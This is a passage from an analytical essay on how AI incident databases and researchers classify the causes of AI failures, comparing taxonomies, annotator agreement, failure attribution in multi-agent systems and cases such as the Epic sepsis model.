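The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. It filed the booksellers' pricing programs under "lack of capability or robustness". In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme for recording causes in the database. An annotator first records what the system was for, which news reports usually make clear. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, uses them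 to infer what technology the system relied on, and then infers the technical causes of the failure. The annotator marks a label "known" if almost certain of it and "potential" if it is only probable.

In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The GMF scheme lists the causes as biased and insufficient training data. The police could have avoided the arrest by asking an Arabic speaker to read the post, but GMF records only technical causes.

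The first 41 incidents had an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes each, or about 304 labels in total. Of these, 148 (48.68 per cent) were known. If nearly all of the 49 or so goals were known, then about 39 per cent of the methods and causes were known, so many of the recorded causes were informed guesses.

Several labels on one incident do not necessarily mean that annotators disagreed, because a failure can have more than one cause. For example, a system may have biased data that nobody can detect because the model is opaque. Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement as a sign that a failure is hard to diagnose, but they did not publish a measure of how often annotators disagreed.

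The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page currently lists the most common known causes as generalisation failure (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and the hazard of generating misinformation (36). The common label closest to context ignorance is "incomplete data attribute capture", a potential cause of 20 incidents. Its name suggests that the system's data left out something relevant. None of the most common labels refers to a wrong objective or an attack, but this doesn't show that such causes are rare, because annotators can create new labels and may have split one cause across several labels.

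"Generalisation failure" is especially hard to match with the four causes because it could describe both the simulated car that had never learned to detect ambulances, which lacked a fact, and the agent that collected keys, which did not lack one.

These totals show little about how often causes occur together. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted 188 incidents with GMF labels, out of more than 750 in the database. The counts for the five most common known causes alone add up to 232, so some incidents must have at least two causes.

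### Where other schemes put missing context

An early scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed three causes of failure, defined on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. "Specification" means the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. "Robustness" means the system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs. "Assurance" means nobody could adequately monitor or control the system.

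Missing context could count as a failure of either specification or robustness. The missile warning computer that received a training tape behaved unsafely because of its input, but it also did something its designers did not intend. Attackers usually work through a system's inputs too, so "robustness" covers both context ignorance and exploitation. Annotators applied specification 45 times, robustness 35 times and assurance 16 times, and called the cause unknown or unclear 22 times. These 118 labels cover about 100 incidents, so here too some incidents received more than one label.

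*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about AI policy too often take for granted that the products work. It divides failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Attacks have their own category within failures after deployment, but there is none for missing context, so those cases would have to be divided among the other categories. If no available data could support the decision, as when Michigan inferred intent from wage records, the task was arguably impossible. If the designers left out a fact they could have included, that was an engineering failure. If the world changed after the launch, it was a failure after deployment.

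This arrangement is useful in practice because each category points to the people who should have acted. But it separates failures that the same information would have prevented, so counting the failures in each category would not show how many were due to missing facts.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *agreement expected by chance*) / (1 − *agreement expected by chance*)

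If two people agree on 80 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Engineers who classify failures in their own systems can agree very closely. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. When they relabelled 31 of the incidents, agreement (kappa) was 0.89. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports 0.93 for root causes, but this was the best result after several rounds of labelling, and the researchers classified incidents with more than one cause by the most prominent one.

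These engineers had internal records and used categories that correspond to parts of a system. They also had rules for doubtful cases, which can raise agreement without making the answers more accurate. Investigators who followed a rule that every missing price ceiling counts as a wrong objective would all agree about the booksellers' programs, but they would not have settled whether the multiplier was a goal or a method.

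Agreement varies more for teams of AI agents built on language models. The best-known scheme for classifying their failures, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: the design of the system, coordination between agents, and checking of the work. Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 on 15 records. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a language model applying the scheme matched expert labels with 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. In the paper's own check of 40 records, a person and a model chose the same main label in 87.5 per cent.

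A larger test produced less agreement. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, adapted the scheme into four categories and had three people independently label 536 failures. Kappa was 0.62 for the main category but 0.81 for the type of event where the failure began. A fourth person, who could overrule the others, then reviewed each case. The final set of categories differed from the three annotators' combined set in 21 per cent of cases.

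In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators agreed more on broad categories than on narrow ones, with label overlap scores of 0.82 and 0.73. This favours the four causes, which are broad. But in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 when judging whether agents' statements were properly grounded, which is fairly close to judging whether the agents had the facts they needed.

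The wording of a category can affect agreement as much as the evidence does. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a language model that labelled failed tasks. Its kappa for the timeout category was 0.48 with the original definition, but fell to zero with more elaborate instructions because the model never chose that category.

### Which step to blame

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step, rather than sorting failures into categories. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they count the earliest.

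Even with this definition, three experts were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. They discussed those cases until they agreed, so the published labels don't show how uncertain the original judgements were. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) left the disagreements between their experts unresolved. Three experts separately marked every step they thought had caused a failure in 289 records. Of the steps that anyone blamed, all three experts blamed 16.2 per cent, two blamed 27.8 per cent and only one blamed 56.1 per cent. On these figures, if one expert blamed a step, there was about a 48 per cent chance that another expert, chosen at random, also blamed it.

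In and colleagues explain that experts disagree about how the agents should have done the job. One expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write a program. The researchers argue that the poor scores in the earlier study came from insisting on a single right answer. They found that models from 2025 agreed with the experts much more than chance would predict when ranking the suspect steps.

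Two experts could blame different steps for the same missing fact, so disagreement about steps does not always mean disagreement about causes. But the rule of blaming the earliest mistake is a convention, like the Shapley value's way of dividing credit between repairs. Investigators using a different convention would blame a different mistake in the same record.

### Bad information or a bad system

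In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) proposes a simpler division that might be easier to apply, between failures of information and failures of systems. When the data are false, old or incomplete, he holds the people who maintain them accountable and asks for better checking and updating. When a system behaves in ways its designers did not anticipate, he holds the designers and those who authorised it accountable and asks for more testing and research.

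His main example is the February 2026 strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran. By his account, an American Tomahawk missile killed 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated targeting data. A Defense Intelligence Agency database listed the school as a military facility, although it had been separate from the neighbouring compound for at least ten years.

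The repair test supports Santoro's diagnosis if the investigation's account is right. Assuming the commanders would not knowingly have attacked a school, a correct record would have prevented the strike without a change to the objective or the code. A fresh check before the strike would also have prevented it, because anyone who looked at the site could have discovered that it was a school. Santoro does not establish what part AI played in choosing the target, so Minab is a better example of missing information than of an AI failure.

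He adds that a person consulting the same database would have made the same mistake. This is a useful test of whether the information was at fault, but it assumes the person would consult nothing else. The officers who received the false missile warning in 1960 rejected it, partly because they knew that Khrushchev was in New York.

The division is hard to apply to systems that learn. Santoro counts gaps and bias in training data as system failures, so the car that had never learned about ambulances would have a system failure, even though it lacked a fact about the road. The program that ranked patients by cost would presumably be a system failure too, since he includes misleading proxies in that category. But the remedy there was a new target, which is not among the remedies he lists for bad systems. He calls the distinction only a first cut. His most useful proposal may be that investigators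 should not blame the data or the system without also examining the other.

### The Epic sepsis model

Santoro's other example of bad information is a model from the medical records company Epic Systems that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He says the model missed about two-thirds of cases at the University of Michigan's hospitals because the records it used were incomplete, late and inconsistently coded.

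The figure comes from Wong and colleagues (2021), *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which examined 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 with sepsis. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, while raising alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score 63 per cent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

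Wong and colleagues measured how well the model worked, but their comparison could not show that poor records caused the result. There are at least two other explanations.

| Explanation | Change that would test it | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Records were incomplete or late | Complete the records and keep the model | Context ignorance |
| The model had learned a poor definition of when sepsis begins | Retrain it on a better definition with the same records | Objective misspecification |
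| The model had learned from patients at other hospitals | Retrain it on local patients | Unsuitable training examples |

Epic's response addressed more than the records. STAT News reported in 2022 that the company was changing the model's inputs, adopting a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Because Epic made these changes at the same time, an improvement would not show which problem had mattered most.

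A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found that the model ranked such pairs of patients correctly 87 per cent of the time using predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Early records also contain fewer test results, so missing information may explain part of the drop. But completing the records on time would not necessarily give the model an early signal, so Santoro's diagnosis is too confident.

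### Finding what the method looks for

Some safety researchers would expect this disagreement. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that blaming an accident on a root cause is fundamentally wrong. Complex systems have many defences, so it takes several small failures, each harmless alone, to cause a disaster. People who already know the outcome then pick out one of these failures, partly because they want something specific to blame.

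In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual assumed a model of how accidents happen, and the authors argue that the causes an investigation finds reflect that model. Those causes then become the things to fix, so a factor missing from the manual is likely to go unfixed.

AI incident schemes show the same tendency. GMF annotators look for technical causes and find almost four per incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) used a scheme that also covers how people use a system, and it traced most of its 499 incidents to problems of use. The two sets of incidents differ, which may explain part of the contrast. GMF's procedure could also reinforce earlier findings, because annotators see the causes others gave for similar incidents before choosing their own.

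The objection applies to the repair test too. An investigator who considers only four repairs can find only four causes. The agent that collected keys needed different training examples, which is a fifth repair, and many of the other failures would have been less serious if the system had had less authority. Paeth and colleagues also note that establishing that an AI system caused a harm requires knowing what would have happened without it, which may be impossible.

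Cook's argument is strongest against naming a single cause, but it does not show that every description of a failure is equally good. Even if an accident required five conditions, engineers would still have to decide which to change, and some changes are cheaper or prevent more future accidents than others.

### Does the label predict the repair?

A category of failure may be better judged by whether it helps predict which fix will work than by how often investigators agree on it. Suppose engineers supply the missing fact in 100 failures that investigators had labelled context ignorance and 100 labelled wrong objective. If this prevents 60 failures in the first group and 10 in the second, the label is useful, even if the investigators often disagreed about individual cases. The label would not help predict when supplying the fact works if it prevented 35 failures in each group, however well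 the investigators agreed.

Luan and colleagues recorded failed runs by AI agents and replayed each one up to the step where an annotator or their method had located the problem. They then gave the agent an instruction suited to the type of failure, such as to resolve an error before continuing. A single intervention of this kind repaired 20.15 per cent of the 536 failures. The best method that restarted the whole task repaired 6.90 per cent, even with three attempts.

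The result supports diagnosing failures over just trying again, but the comparison with full restarts does not show how much of the benefit came from knowing the type of failure and how much from knowing where it began. About four in five failures remained. The categories, which include ignoring a constraint and repeating steps without progress, describe symptoms more than causes.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of missing information. It describes training small language models to share facts that only one of them had. The table gives the percentage of conversations with each type of failure.

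| Type of failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between agents | 67.8% | 62.0% |
| Checking the work or stopping at the right time | 58.8% | 53.5% |
| Specification and system design | 88.2% | 88.3% |

A remedy for missing information reduced coordination failures and left specification failures unchanged, as one would expect if the categories reflect real differences. But the reduction was small, and checking failures fell by almost as much. A language model assigned the labels, and the "specification" category covers things like agents departing from their assigned task, which is different from designers choosing the wrong objective.

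The changes to deployed systems are more persuasive where engineers kept everything else fixed. The program that ranked patients by cost improved greatly when it had a new target but no new facts about the patients. Radiologists became slightly more accurate when they received a patient's history, with no change in their aims. In both cases the type of repair matched the diagnosed cause of failure, but the researchers chose these cases partly because they expected the repair to work.

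In a fair test, investigators would label a varied set of failures before anyone tried to fix them, then apply every type of repair to every failure. None of these studies did that for the four causes. The test is impossible for a stopped benefit payment or a market crash, because nobody can rerun those events. It is now practical for software agents, because investigators can repeatedly replay a recorded failure to the same point and then supply the missing fact, correct the objective or do neither.
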